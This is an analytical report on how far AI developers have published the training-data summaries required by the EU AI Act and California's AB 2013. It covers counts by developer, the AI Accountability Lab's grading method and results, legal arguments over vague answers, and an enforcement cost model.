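The ranges are judgments, and only the first two rest on rates that researchers have measured many times. The estimates apply only to the EU. Under California's law, a large developer would probably publish about as often as in the EU, because the "high-level summary" requires so little. For the small firms that the law also covers, the smallest trial sponsors are a better guide, and the New York search suggests that even their 40% rate may be too high.

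## How many AI developers have published the required documents

Even without a legal duty, many developers write a model card, a page that describes what a model is for and how they built it. Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face and found that 44.2% of models had a model card, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. The cards varied widely in structure and content, and few followed the published guidelines.

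Hugging Face hosts many experiments and hobby projects, so 44.2% is a poor guide to large companies, which usually wrote something about each major model, though very little. Open Future reproduced everything that three of them said about training data in documents released with new models in late 2025. OpenAI's single sentence on GPT-5 named three sources: the public internet, partner companies, and OpenAI's own users, trainers and researchers. Google listed six kinds of data for Gemini 3 Pro, and Mistral listed four for Mistral Large 3. None of the three companies gave the size of its training data or named a dataset in these passages.

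### From five summaries to 80

The main count of EU training summaries comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, whose work Mozilla funds. The researchers first used search engines, with phrases such as "public summary of training content", and the web-search features of Google and ChatGPT. They then manually checked the page that hosts the model or its model card, the developer's legal or compliance page, and the technical report. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries. To find other developers, they searched the European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue of open models.

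By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found five documents. Four were clearly training summaries: Hugging Face's for SmolLM3, the Swiss AI Initiative's for Apertus, Bria AI's for the image generator Bria 3.2, and that of SpeakLeash, a Polish open collaboration, for Bielik v3. The fifth was a file Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model. It roughly followed the Commission's template, but Microsoft had not called it a training summary, and the researchers were unsure whether the company meant it as one.

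A search like this can miss documents, but it was probably right about the big companies. In January, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral didn't reply. On 24 March, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) still counted four developers with a summary, all of them small or open-source.

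OpenAI seems to have published training summaries in June. A copy of its help page on the AI Act from 3 June did not mention them, but a copy from 26 June had a line introducing them.

In a separate count that summer, Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* found summaries for eleven models from seven developers: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Hugging Face. It found none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. It missed Bria AI's summary, which the Dublin researchers had found in January, so even a careful count can be incomplete.

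By 7 August, five days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 public summaries and thought that 20 more were missing. Its *Discovered Public Summaries* listed 44 by 21 August. By 2 December the lab had found 80 and judged that 46 models lacked one.

| Date (2026) | Counted by | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Blankvoort and colleagues | 5, including Microsoft's unlabelled file | not counted |
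| Summer, before enforcement | Maynard | 11 models from 7 developers | not counted |
| 7 August | AI Accountability Lab | 39 | 20 |
| 21 August | AI Accountability Lab | 44 | not given |
| 2 December | AI Accountability Lab | 80 | 46 |

### Who has published, and for which models

The AI Accountability Lab names the developer of every model on its December lists, so anyone can sort them by company.

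| Developer | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 |
| ByteDance | 4 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 14 |
| Bria AI | 2 | 1 |
| NVIDIA | 2 | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | 0 |
| Amazon | 1 | 1 |
| Black Forest Labs | 1 | 4 |
| Cohere | 1 | 3 |
| 15 other developers | 21 | 0 |
| IBM | 0 | 4 |
| Almawave | 0 | 3 |
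| WRITER | 0 | 2 |
| ServiceNow | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the 15 others are European: Aleph Alpha, Domyn, Fastweb, Hugging Face, OpenLLM France, Pleias, SpeakLeash, the Swiss AI Initiative and Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Adobe, Midjourney and Thinking Machines are from the United States, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent are from China.

Of the 32 developers the lab has checked on the two lists, 28 have published at least one summary. The four that have published none are IBM, Almawave, WRITER and ServiceNow, which account for ten of the 46 missing summaries. The other 36 are for models from companies that have published a summary for at least one other model.

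The lab found no summary for 14 Google models, the most of any developer and nearly a third of all the models missing one. Google has published summaries for Gemini 3 Pro and its open model Gemma 4, but the lab found none for its smaller and faster Gemini Flash models, its video generator Veo 3.1 or its robotics models. Some of the gap may come from how Google groups its models, since it published summaries for broad families, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote one for each model.

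The lab found no summary for six of Anthropic's Claude models, with version numbers from 4.1 to 4.6, but it found one for every later Claude model on its lists, starting with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The oldest of the six, Claude Opus 4.1, came out on 5 August 2025, three days after the duty began. Anthropic evidently started writing summaries in 2026 and hasn't written them for the models it released before then.

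OpenAI has been less consistent. It has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, its open-weight model GPT-OSS or its video generator Sora 2. It must also publish a summary for GPT-5, but that model is on neither of OpenAI's lists.

### Chinese developers

In early August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary. The AI Accountability Lab said DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei had recently released models without one. It thought the AI Office should take particular interest because Moonshot's Kimi K3 was reportedly on a par with the larger American models.

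Four months later the lab had found eight summaries from Chinese developers. ByteDance had published four, MiniMax two, and DeepSeek and Tencent one each. ByteDance's summaries cover the language model Seed 2.0 Pro, two versions of its Seedance video generator, and the image generator Seedream 5.0 Pro.

Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot and Xiaomi are still on neither list, so the absence of Chinese models from the missing list can't mean that every Chinese developer has complied. Either the lab has not yet checked these companies' models one by one, or it isn't sure which ones the companies have placed on the EU market, the step that triggers the duty.

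### The newest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. On 2 December, none of these models was on either of its developer's lists, and neither was Google's Gemini 4.

For Anthropic, this probably reflects a delay in the lab's work. Anthropic wrote a new summary when it moved from version 5 of Fable and Mythos to version 5.1, so it would be odd for it to stop doing so at 5.2. The lab found some companies' summaries only by following several links or by accident.

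OpenAI may not think it has to publish a new summary for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that its disclosures apply to that model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If GPT-6.2 Astra is a later release of the same model, OpenAI could argue that the September document already covers it.

Whether that is enough depends on how much changed. The European Commission lets one summary cover several models or versions if the content would be identical, but requires the developer to make clear which ones it covers. The phrase about subsequent releases doesn't name GPT-6.2 Astra, so readers have to guess whether a later model belongs to the same lifecycle. The summary gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date for some of the training data. If OpenAI has since trained the model on newer data, an updated summary is due no later than early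 March 2027.

### Why 80 out of 126 is not a compliance rate

Dividing the 80 summaries by the 126 entries on both lists gives 63%, but this figure includes models for which the law doesn't require a summary.

At least 14 of the 80 summaries cover models released before 2 August 2025, for which developers have until August 2027 to publish. Twelve are for Microsoft models, mostly from the Phi series, which began in 2023. The other two are for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, from July 2025, and Pleias 1.0, from 2024. The lab leaves models of that age off its list of missing summaries, so counting them among the published ones overstates compliance. Without the 14, developers have published summaries for 66 of 112 models, or 59%.

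The units also don't match, because one summary sometimes covers several models, while the missing list counts each model separately. The Swiss AI Initiative's first summary covers four versions of Apertus, and NVIDIA has one for its whole Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family. Existing summaries might also cover some models on the missing list. If Luna's summary covers Sol and Terra, Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro covers five later Flash models, the one for Gemma 4 covers DiffusionGemma, and Bria AI's summary for FIBO covers FIBO 1.5, those nine models would bring the rate up to 75 of 112, or 67%.

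That is generous to the developers, because the European Commission expects a separate summary when a company builds one model from another using different training data. The new summary only has to describe the additional data and refer readers to the original model's summary. The AI Accountability Lab intends to treat cases like Luna and Sol as separate models, each with its own duty to publish, partly because both probably pose systemic risk under the Act.

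The lab also says its list of models with missing summaries is preliminary. It may include models that don't need a summary, or whose summaries exist somewhere the researchers didn't look. If a quarter of the 46 turned out not to need one, the rate would be 66 of 100.

Errors that make the rate too high are harder to see. The lists leave out GPT-5 and everything from five large Chinese developers. If each of those five had released four covered models, matching the number of summaries ByteDance has, the denominator would grow by 20 and the rate would fall to 50%.

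| Assumptions | Models with a summary | Models that owe one | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's lists as they stand | 80 | 126 | 63% |
| Without 14 summaries not due until August 2027 | 66 | 112 | 59% |
| Same, and existing summaries cover nine related models | 75 | 112 | 67% |
| Same as the second row, but a quarter of the missing models owe nothing | 66 | 100 | 66% |
| Same as the second row, plus 20 unlisted Chinese models | 66 | 132 | 50% |

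Developers have probably published summaries for between half and two-thirds of the models that require one. The clinical trial record and the other disclosure laws suggested 75% by August 2027, so developers have eight months to reach that level. The real figure could be below half once unexamined models are counted, because researchers started with famous companies and open models and may never notice a small firm that sells a specialised model to other businesses.

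The share of summaries published on time is lower, though the lists give only an upper limit. At least six of the 66 summaries were late: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and the three Ministral 3 models all came out in November or December 2025, and as of March none of their developers had published a summary. Another 46 models still have no summary, so developers met the deadline for at most 60 of 112 models, or 54%. The true share is probably much lower, because summaries for all other models that companies outside the original four released before late March 2026 must also have been late, unless the researchers overlooked one.

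Readers can sometimes calculate the delay from the document. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) lists 11 December 2025 as the day the company placed the model on the EU market and 30 July 2026 as the day it last updated the summary. The update came 231 days after release and three days before the Commission could impose a fine. The label "v1" suggests, but doesn't prove, that this was the first version. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is also labelled v1 and is dated 29 July, but Maynard had apparently counted a summary for that model before then.

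Recent documents seem to have come out more promptly. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated 2 September, the day before the model reached the EU market. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July, one day before Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long safety report that the company publishes with a new model. Each developer chooses the dates on its own documents, so they are evidence of when it finished writing them, not of when it published them.

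### California

No one seems to have made a similar count for California. The documents have no standard title to search for, and nobody knows how many developers must publish one. Because AB 2013 covers systems and services instead of models, a single page about ChatGPT might satisfy it for several models, so the number of pages would be a poor measure of how many models they cover.

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have posted the broad first filings that PYMNTS described around the 1 January 2026 deadline. xAI, which has challenged California's law in court, has published two summaries under the European law, one for Grok 4.5 and one for a voice model.

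Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, thinks that a chatbot wrote all of Anthropic's page, judging by its many headings and bullet points with bold labels. Johnston concludes that Anthropic and its peers aren't taking the California law seriously. Formatting is weak evidence of who wrote a page, and a lawyer could check a chatbot's draft as carefully as a colleague's. Still, if a chatbot did write the page, that suggests a company can satisfy the law with little work.

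*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) treats the two laws together, as requirements to summarise a training dataset's contents. The requirements overlap a good deal, but neither document can replace the other. The European template has no field on whether the data include personal information, and California doesn't require the names of crawlers or of the AI models that produced synthetic data.

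In its European summary for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and says that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 produced some of the synthetic data. It also says that it filters the data to reduce personal information, but not whether any is left. A California page might not name the crawler, so one document may not substitute for the other.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in their timing than in their documents. Both had met California's demand for a summary, at least on its face, months before either published a European one, so they evidently had people who could describe their training data and lawyers willing to approve the description. They probably published the European summary later because it is more detailed and because, for a year, the Commission couldn't fine anyone for missing it.

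### Enforcement, new releases or better searching

The number of summaries the lab has found grew sixteenfold between January and December 2026. Developers may have published them because fines were coming, but the count would also have grown if companies had released more models or if the researchers had become better at finding existing documents.

Maynard favoured the explanation that the companies with summaries were mainly those that had recently launched a new model, while those without were mostly waiting for the 2027 deadline for older models. This fits Microsoft's old Phi models, but not the companies that Maynard named as lacking summaries. Anthropic had released at least six models since August 2025 and Mistral had launched Mistral Large 3 in December, so both already had to publish summaries.

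New releases also can't explain why summaries for models from November and December 2025 appeared only in mid-2026. If companies wrote summaries as a routine part of launching a model, they would have published them at launch. By 21 August, Anthropic had published six summaries, Mistral five and xAI two. Maynard had found none from any of them shortly before enforcement began. Earlier searches may have missed a few, but Maynard and the Dublin researchers had both checked these companies specifically. The approach of fines is the best explanation for why the large Western developers published summaries between June and August.

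The lab's list grew by 36 summaries between 21 August and 2 December. Eleven of these are for older Microsoft models that don't need one until 2027. Microsoft may have posted some of the 11 long before the lab listed them. Maynard had already counted a whole family of Phi-4 models in the summer, when the lab listed only one. Another eight summaries, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, seem to be for new releases. The other 17 come mostly from developers that were not on the August list, including NVIDIA, Aleph Alpha, Midjourney and the French group Pleias.

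The list of models without summaries grew faster than the list of summaries, from 20 models to 46. Summaries made up 66% of all entries on 7 August and 63% on 2 December. That share should have risen if enforcement had steadily pushed developers to fill the gaps. The researchers were adding companies and models to both lists during this time, which could hide a real improvement among the developers they already followed, but most of the growth since August looks like new releases and wider searching.

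The Chinese summaries are the most likely exception. The lab had noted in early August that DeepSeek and Tencent had none, so it had probably looked for their summaries, and both appeared on its list only after 21 August. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Virkkunen didn't tell Euractiv which companies had received them, so the timing only suggests that the requests prompted the summaries. ByteDance, DeepSeek or Tencent might have been preparing summaries anyway once fines became possible.

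Enforcement seems to have changed how developers handle new releases more than how they handle models already out. Writing the first summary takes the most work. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra repeats most of the GPT-5.2 summary word for word, with new dates, a larger size band for video and a different list of models used to generate the synthetic data. A company that has one summary can produce the next in a few days, and could cover its older models almost as quickly. Anthropic hasn't published summaries for the six Claude models on the missing list. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.2 after its release, but apparently not for GPT-5.

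## Whether the published documents are useful or box-ticking

OpenAI could write its GPT-6 Astra summary quickly because it reused most of the text from its GPT-5.2 summary. Reusing text helps readers only if the original was informative. A developer is box-ticking if it fills in every field of the Commission's template but withholds the information the fields are meant to disclose.

### One field filled in two ways

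In the field for large public datasets, developers must name and link every dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Apertus 1.5 models, names 18, six each for text, audio and images. Nearly all entries have a link, a short description and a licence. One is FineWeb-2, a multilingual collection of web text filtered from Common Crawl. A newspaper could download FineWeb-2 and search it for its own web address to learn whether its articles were in the collection before the institute filtered it.

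OpenAI wrote one sentence in the same field for GPT-6 Astra, stating that the training data "includes text from Common Crawl". Common Crawl publishes snapshots of the web collected at different times. If the newspaper began blocking Common Crawl's crawler in June 2023, earlier snapshots may contain its articles, but later ones should not. OpenAI did not name the snapshots it used, so the newspaper can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra's training data could include its work.

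OpenAI also ticked the boxes for public image, audio and video datasets but named none. That is lawful only if no dataset exceeded the 3% threshold. OpenAI would then have needed at least 34 datasets for each type, because 33 of equal size would each make up slightly more than 3%. It may have used that many, but it would have had to spread its data very evenly across them.

For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic named Common Crawl and mentioned "specialized datasets" on GitHub and Hugging Face without naming any. It also ticked the box for images but named no image dataset. Checking only for blank fields would not reveal these omissions.

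### How the Dublin researchers grade a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template down into 242 metrics, such as whether the developer gives its name and whether its contact details lead to a specific contact point instead of a general business address. The metrics fall into eight sections. Seven follow the template, and the eighth covers the document itself, including how easily people can find it and export a copy.

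Each metric counts towards one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, which measures how well the developer provides the information. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which measures whether a reader such as a rightsholder could act on the information.

A grader gives each metric 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. The grader then multiplies this by a weight from 1 to 25. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, the researchers chose the weights by judging how important each piece of information is and what its absence would mean. The correct format for a date has a weight of 1, while each of the four metrics on the list of crawled domains has a weight of 25. Graders skip metrics that don't apply. The final score is the points earned as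 a percentage of those available, and the lab converts it to a letter:

| Grade | Minimum score |
|---|---|
| A+ | 95% |
| A | 90% |
| B+ | 80% |
| B | 75% |
| C+ | 60% |
| C | 50% |
| D+ | 40% |
| D | 25% |
| F | 0% |

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), a report on one OpenAI summary, gives OpenAI a usefulness score of 24.1% for crawled data, or 20 out of 83 points. OpenAI earned the 20 points for explaining clearly what its crawler is for and how it behaves. It lost 13 points for including irrelevant material in its description of the websites, and it received none of the 50 points for a domain list that is easy to open and read.

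### The grades

By 2 December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries it had found. Its *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives the scores for each section, so anyone can compare developers on the same part of the form.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency (%) | Usefulness (%) | Usefulness of crawled-data section (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | 94–97 | 97 | 100, not applicable to one |
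| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | 86–90 | 96–97 | 100, not applicable to one |
| Bria AI | 2 | 85–86 | 95–96 | not applicable |
| Hugging Face | 1 | 81 | 85 | not applicable |
| Adobe | 1 | 71 | 82 | 100 |
| NVIDIA | 2 | 62–75 | 70–73 | 39–100 |
| Mistral | 5 | 54–58 | 58 | 39 |
| Google | 2 | 60–61 | 53 | 39 |
| xAI | 2 | 57–71 | 51–55 | 39–51 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 57–60 | 48–49 | 24 |
| Meta | 3 | 53 | 48–49 | 24 |
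| OpenAI | 6 | 64–69 | 42–47 | 24 |
| Microsoft | 8 | 32–71 | 24–50 | 39, not applicable to two |
| Midjourney | 1 | 38 | 45 | 24 |
| ByteDance | 4 | 51–54 | 39–44 | 24–39 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 43 | 41 | 0 |

Of the 64 summaries, 46 received a C or C+ for transparency and 44 received a C or lower for usefulness. The lab defines a usefulness grade of C or lower as "not transparent and useful". Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. Ten summaries received a B+ or better on both measures. They come from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Bria AI, Hugging Face and Domyn, none of which is among the largest developers.

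Counting summaries gives extra weight to companies that write one for each model and reuse the text. Anthropic's eight summaries score within three percentage points of each other on transparency and within one point on usefulness. But counting developers instead gives a similar result. Only six of the 28 have a summary that scores B+ or better on both measures.

A developer's size doesn't fully explain its grades. Adobe received a B+ for usefulness, while Midjourney, a far smaller company, received a D+.

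If a B+ on both measures counts as complete, these grades give a rough first count of ten complete summaries. Two of them, for Pleias 1.0 and SmolLM3, were not due until 2027. The other eight cover about 7% of the 112 models that seem to need one, though five summaries that were already due have not been graded. The record of other disclosure laws suggested that 15% would be complete.

### The same fields in three summaries

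Reading the summaries side by side shows what the grades reflect. The Apertus 1.5 summary here is the version dated 17 July 2026.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Apertus 1.5 (Swiss National AI Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | 18 named datasets |
| Crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | ticked "yes", no name |
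| Period of crawling | about March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | left out |
| Most relevant domains | kinds of website | kinds of website, and endings such as ".com" | left out |
| Training on users' data | yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | yes, from chats and coding sessions | no |
| Models that produced synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among others | kinds of model only | ticked "yes", no names |

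The template requires domain names in the form "example.com", but Anthropic wrote that its sources include top-level domains "such as .com, .org, and .net". A publisher with a .com address learns almost nothing from that. OpenAI listed categories such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals".

In August the lab reported that no developer had named the sites it crawled, but a few seem to have done so since. By December the lab had scored the crawled-data sections of 51 summaries for usefulness, and four had received full marks: Pleias 1.0, Apertus 1.5, Adobe Firefly, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family. Under the lab's weights, a summary with no domain list can't score above about 51%, so those four presumably provide a list or a link to one. The other 47 scored 51% or less, including every one it scored from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI.

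OpenAI's summary gives March 2013 as the start date for its crawled data, but OpenAI was founded in 2015, and the crawled-data section covers only material that the developer or someone acting for it collected. The date may describe when the pages first appeared, or OpenAI may have included older data that another organisation collected. Either way, a website owner can't use it to work out when GPTBot visited.

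Another common fault is that companies describe what they might do instead of what they did. In the field on removing illegal content, OpenAI says its measures "may include" automated filters and keyword rules. Anthropic writes that its crawlers "may be exposed to" most kinds of public online data, and that they obey websites' instructions "where appropriate". A photographer can't tell from the summary whether Anthropic obeyed an instruction not to crawl a particular site.

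The template asks whether the developer has licensed data from rightsholders and provides boxes for "yes" and "no". OpenAI added a third box, "Other (see below)", ticked it, and wrote that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include access to content. Answering "yes" would not have required it to name any partners.

According to the AI Accountability Lab, some companies, including Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them. xAI's summary for Grok doesn't mention removing child sexual abuse material, although the template specifically names it as a reason to filter. The lab also found that the summaries mention none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training, and that some companies used the form for marketing.

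Microsoft's file for Phi-4 is the worst of the 64 files. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Phi-4 is an older model whose summary isn't due until August 2027, so Microsoft has time to replace the file.

Many of the summaries are hard to find, but this barely affects their grades, because being easy to find has a weight of 1 and being published alongside the model has a weight of 3.

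The summaries contain some new facts. Users of ChatGPT and Claude can learn that OpenAI and Anthropic train on their conversations under certain settings. OpenAI disclosed that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than a million hours of video, and Anthropic disclosed that it may train on data from its employees' use of internal-only models. The summaries are most useful to people curious about a model in general, and least useful to publishers and artists trying to enforce their rights, even though the law names them as the main beneficiaries.

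### How far to trust the grades

The graders are not neutral. Mozilla funded the work, employs one of its three authors, and had earlier campaigned with Open Future for a stricter template. Blankvoort and colleagues say they wanted to support the Act's goal of protecting rights. They have published their metrics, weights and notes, so developers can challenge specific scores.

One researcher scored every metric for the first five summaries, then went through the scores with a second researcher. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence that the grades are consistent, because the second researcher did not score the summaries independently. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the grades with rightsholders or regulators, so "usefulness" is their own estimate of what would help a publisher.

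The way the lab combines the scores also affects the grades. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of the section scores, but the published figures pool all the points, which gives more influence to sections with many heavily weighted metrics. If the eight sections counted equally, GPT-5.5's usefulness score would rise from 47.5% to 58.3%, and Claude Opus 5's would rise from 48.9% to 58.9%, based on the section scores in the AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Both would move from a D+ to a C. The first Apertus summary would slip from an A+ to an A, still far above both.

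Some small developers may also score well because they have less to disclose. A developer that did not crawl the web answers "no" and skips the rest of that section. This seems to be why ten summaries have 100% for transparency on crawled data but no usefulness score. Bria AI trains only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little. The section on public datasets allows a fairer comparison because most developers have to fill it in. Its usefulness score is 100% for Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and Hugging Face, 44% for Anthropic, 7% for OpenAI and 0% for Google. The small developers are still well ahead, so their simpler data can't explain the whole difference.

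The method can also give scores that are too high. Anthropic described its private datasets only as covering "diverse domains and content types". That part of the summary scored 35% for transparency but 100% for usefulness, because the only usefulness metric that applied was whether an ordinary reader could understand the description.

In other places the lab demands more than the law does. It treats the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward developers that volunteer information. It marked down GPT-5.5 for omitting regional and demographic details, which the template requires only if they are readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. A C grade therefore does not show that a developer broke the law, and the lab says only that low-scoring summaries are "potentially in breach". The lab also assumes that a summary's statements are correct unless the summary contradicts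 them, so a high score is not evidence that they are true.

Blankvoort and colleagues offered to discuss their findings with the four developers that had clearly published summaries by January. When they wrote, only the Apertus team had replied. It accepted the faults they had found, promised to take them into account in its next summary, and said the work could help small and open developers fill in the form.

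In that next summary, the Swiss National AI Institute ticked "yes" for crawlers and left out the rest of the section, as the table above shows. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation dated 5 August, gave the summary 0% for the usefulness of that section and a C and a C+ overall. By December the summary had 100% for the section, a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The institute may have corrected the form, or the lab may have changed its view of what the institute owed. So even a team that publishes its training data can fill in this section badly, and one section can move a summary by several grades.

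### Compared with voluntary disclosure

Even vague summaries can improve on what developers published by choice. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* in the 2025 edition quotes Anthropic's general account of how its crawler behaves, then notes that the company's privacy documentation doesn't clarify the specific data sources for Claude 4.

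A year later, the Claude Opus 5 summary gave the crawling period, named Common Crawl, confirmed that Anthropic had licensed some data, and mentioned "acquired physical texts". OpenAI went from one sentence about GPT-5's data to a seven-page form for GPT-6 Astra. The form gave size bands and named the models that produced some of the synthetic data.

The law seems to have made these two companies disclose more about the general make-up of their training data. Their descriptions of web crawling have changed much less. Anthropic had already described how its crawler responds to websites' instructions, and its new summary adds dates but still doesn't name the websites.

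### Checks before publication

Trial sponsors can't be as vague on ClinicalTrials.gov, because the tables require numbers and registry staff check them before posting. A sponsor that wrote "various outcomes improved" instead of each group's measured blood pressure would have to correct the entry and resubmit it.

Reviewers can't use this check to find out whether a sponsor measured blood pressure honestly, but it does prevent the most common fault in AI training summaries, which is giving a general description when asked for specifics. A reviewer could have seen that the domain field in OpenAI's summary contained no domains, even without access to the company's data.

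The European system has no such step, though the AI Office can check afterwards whether developers filled in the template correctly. The European Commission has said it aims to turn the template into an online form. If that form required a file of domain names, developers couldn't submit a paragraph instead, although the form couldn't check whether the file was complete. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend a central portal with such a form, more structured questions, and a guide to what each answer should contain.

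### Whether the law allows vague answers

The developers have a serious defence because the Act requires only a summary. Its preamble calls for a document that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and allows developers to write it in narrative form. The Commission also has to protect trade secrets. Its notice describes the template as a "minimal baseline" and refers to a summary of the main domains in "summarised narrative form". A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's paragraph on kinds of website fits that description.

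Maynard similarly argues that under the Commission's template, no summary can reveal much. But his claim that the template requires no dataset names goes too far, because developers must name large public datasets.

The defence is weakest on the domain list. The field requires developers to provide a list, gives "example.com" as the form of an entry, and suggests a downloadable file, though the notice may mention a narrative. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions from rightsholders about domains "not listed in the Summary", which makes sense only if other domains are listed. The Commission tells rightsholders in its General FAQ that they will receive a list of the top 10% of scraped domains.

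Trade secrecy doesn't justify omitting the list of domains either. The Commission says it weighed developers' confidentiality against rightsholders' interests when it decided how much detail each field should require, so developers may keep licence partners, exact sizes and the mix of sources private. A developer that also omits the domains is claiming protection for confidentiality that the Commission has already taken into account. It could ask a court to rule that the list goes beyond the Act, but it would still have to publish the list until it won.

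The rules are unclear about how to compile the list, and MLex suggested that the vague wording could encourage companies to limit what they disclose. The uncertainty could excuse a list that is shorter than a publisher expected or ranked differently, but not a missing one, because every method of counting produces a list.

The other common faults fall on both sides of the line.

| What the developer wrote | What the template requires | Does the template allow it? |
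|---|---|---|
| Kinds of website | A list of the top 10% of domains (fewer for small companies) | No |
| No name for its crawler | The crawler's name or identifier | No |
| "Common Crawl" with no snapshot | The name of each large public dataset and a link | Doubtful |
| Filters that it "may" use | A general description of the measures taken | Doubtful |
| No named image datasets | The name of each one above the 3% threshold | Only if none exceeds 3% |
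| No regional or demographic details | These details where available, relevant and practicable | Usually |
| No names of licence partners | Whether it has licences, and for what kinds of data | Yes |

The template's requirements for Common Crawl are less clear than the lab suggests. The template gives "snapshots of common crawl" as an example of a public dataset, which implies that developers should identify each large snapshot. But if a developer used 50 snapshots in equal amounts, each would make up at most 2% of its public text and fall below the threshold. Because the template bans splitting datasets, the developer might then have to treat Common Crawl as one dataset, and naming the archive could be enough. The newspaper would still be unable to tell whether its articles were included.

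Most later summaries so far are no fuller than the earlier ones, though they should be if developers had been vague because they misunderstood the template. OpenAI dated its GPT-6 Astra summary 2 September 2026, almost four weeks after the lab had publicly criticised the missing domains, but the crawled-data section still scored 24% for usefulness, the same as in OpenAI's earlier summaries. Anthropic's summary for Claude Haiku 5.5 describes private datasets better than the one for Claude Opus 5, but both scored 24% for crawled data.

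NVIDIA is the exception among the large companies. The section scored 39% in NVIDIA's summary for Nemotron Nano 12B v2 and 100% in its summary for the newer Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family. If the lab's scores are right, a large commercial developer can complete the field in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have listed no domain names.

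## How the AI documentation laws are enforced

If NVIDIA could list the websites it crawled, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably could too. They may have judged that a vague answer costs them less than a full one. Economists describe that kind of choice with a short formula, in which a firm complies when

p × F + L > C

Here p is the chance that a regulator catches the firm and fines it, and F is the fine. L is everything else the firm expects to lose by not complying, such as customers, reputation and staff time spent answering letters. C is the cost of complying, including paperwork and any harm to the firm from making the document public, such as helping somebody sue.

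The formula is a good way to find the weak point in an enforcement system, though companies rarely work it out explicitly. Many obey a law because their lawyers tell them to.

### What a large fine is worth

The US law on clinical trials sets a large fine (F), but the probability of having to pay it (p) is close to zero. A sponsor that ignored a public notice about one trial for a year could owe $4.93 million in daily fines. If posting the results would cost $5,000 in staff time, about a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying the full amount should be enough to make the sponsor post them.

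The FDA's public table showed no fines, though the TrialsTracker had listed 5,652 trials without results. If each of those trials had carried the same independent chance of a fine, the highest plausible chance would be about one in 1,900, using a statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. The expected fine would then be at most $2,600 per trial, roughly half the cost of posting the results. This estimate assumes the FDA decides each case separately, but a single policy change there could raise the chance for every sponsor at once.

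That sponsor would never report if the fine were the only consequence. But sponsors had posted results for 78% of the trials that were due, and those that received a private warning typically posted within weeks. Most of this compliance must have been due to L, or to organisations that obey without weighing the consequences.

The maximum fine in Europe is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory lose nine months' turnover, while a developer with a turnover of €30 billion could lose at most €900 million, or 11 days' turnover.

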